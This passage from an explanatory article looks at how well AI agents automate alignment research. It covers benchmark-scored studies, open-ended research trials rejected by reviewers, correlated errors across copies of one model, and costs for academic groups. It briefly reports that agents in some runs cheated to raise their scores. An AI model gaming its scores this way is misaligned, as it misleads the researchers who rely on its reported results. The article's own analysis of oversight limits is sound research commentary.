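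The agents' methods still drew heavily on published human research, which other agents had surveyed before each August run. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used a single published technique. In a separate sycophancy test without internet access, agents closed 29% of the gap with the survey and 21% without it. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, researchers can help agents more by publishing new methods than by advising them on a particular run.

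### Questions without an automatic score

Both studies used problems for which a computer could score each attempt. Anthropic chose the April problem partly for this reason and calls it unusually well suited to automation. Many alignment questions, such as what it would mean for a model to have a hidden goal, can't be scored this way.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two papers that had been written but not yet published. One, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use and separate credit for GPUs. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work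 as if for a leading conference.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly all the technical problems themselves. They also proposed hypotheses much like the ones the original teams started with, but dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments.

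More money probably wouldn't have helped, because one agent used just over a third of its credit and the other about 40%. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that outscored 28 researchers in the August study. The biggest difference was probably that these agents had no score to check. In August, an agent could see from its score within an hour or so that an idea had failed, but these agents had to judge for themselves whether the evidence was good enough.

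Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software to run the agent, and saw nearly all the same problems. Still, the results describe models from summer 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Better agents could also make mistakes harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that when people have to judge research without a reliable score, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at spotting. The agents' mistakes may not look like human ones, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate.

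Errors may also be more closely correlated, because copies of the same model share the same training. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Five copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it in 20% of cases. A funder who pays for more copies would then gain much less reliability than expected.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner agree that hard-to-judge research is riskier to automate, and give this as a reason for using benchmarks. But agents still need supervision when they work on benchmarks, since in some runs of both studies they cheated to raise their scores.

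Anthropic has released the code for both studies, but no outside team seems to have published a replication of either. Independent replication matters here because Anthropic designed the tests and sells the model that did well on them. The most similar outside study is *Athanor* (2026), in which four agents trained a raw language model until it matched the version its developer had released for general use. The task wasn't alignment research, but it was also scored automatically, and the agents worked in a similar way. They mostly recombined known methods, and all four settled on the same public dataset within an hour. They noticed when training data had the wrong format or difficulty, but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

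### What a small academic group could do

A university group could run a search like the August ones. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H200, so a 30-minute training run would take around an hour and a half. A group with four A100s, a common academic set-up, could train 160 models in about two and a half days. If testing took as long as training, the whole search would take five days. The agents' use of Claude would cost about $960 at the August rate, a quarter of what an Anthropic fellow earns in a week.

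The group could save money by stopping runs early. In the August runs, the agents had typically reached about 80% of their final score a quarter of the way through. Since the top-ranked methods were hardly safer than middling ones in the simulated conversations, the group might learn more from four short searches on different problems than from a single long one.

People would still have to decide what to measure. Before using a benchmark, Chen, Wen and Kirchner read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that it measured the right behaviour. For six benchmarks, that is 300 items, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. At the researchers' rate, this would cost $1,500, more than the cost of the agents' use of Claude. Inventing a benchmark for a new kind of failure would take much longer.

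A group that relies on Claude would also depend on a company whose models it may want to criticise. The group could use an open model as the agent instead, but neither study tested one in that role.

How much agents would help depends on the research question. They could do most of the work for a student who wants to find out which of 50 training methods best reduces sycophancy in a small open model. They would be less help in defining deception precisely enough to measure it, and a student working on that would still need regular time with an experienced supervisor, which is already hard to get.
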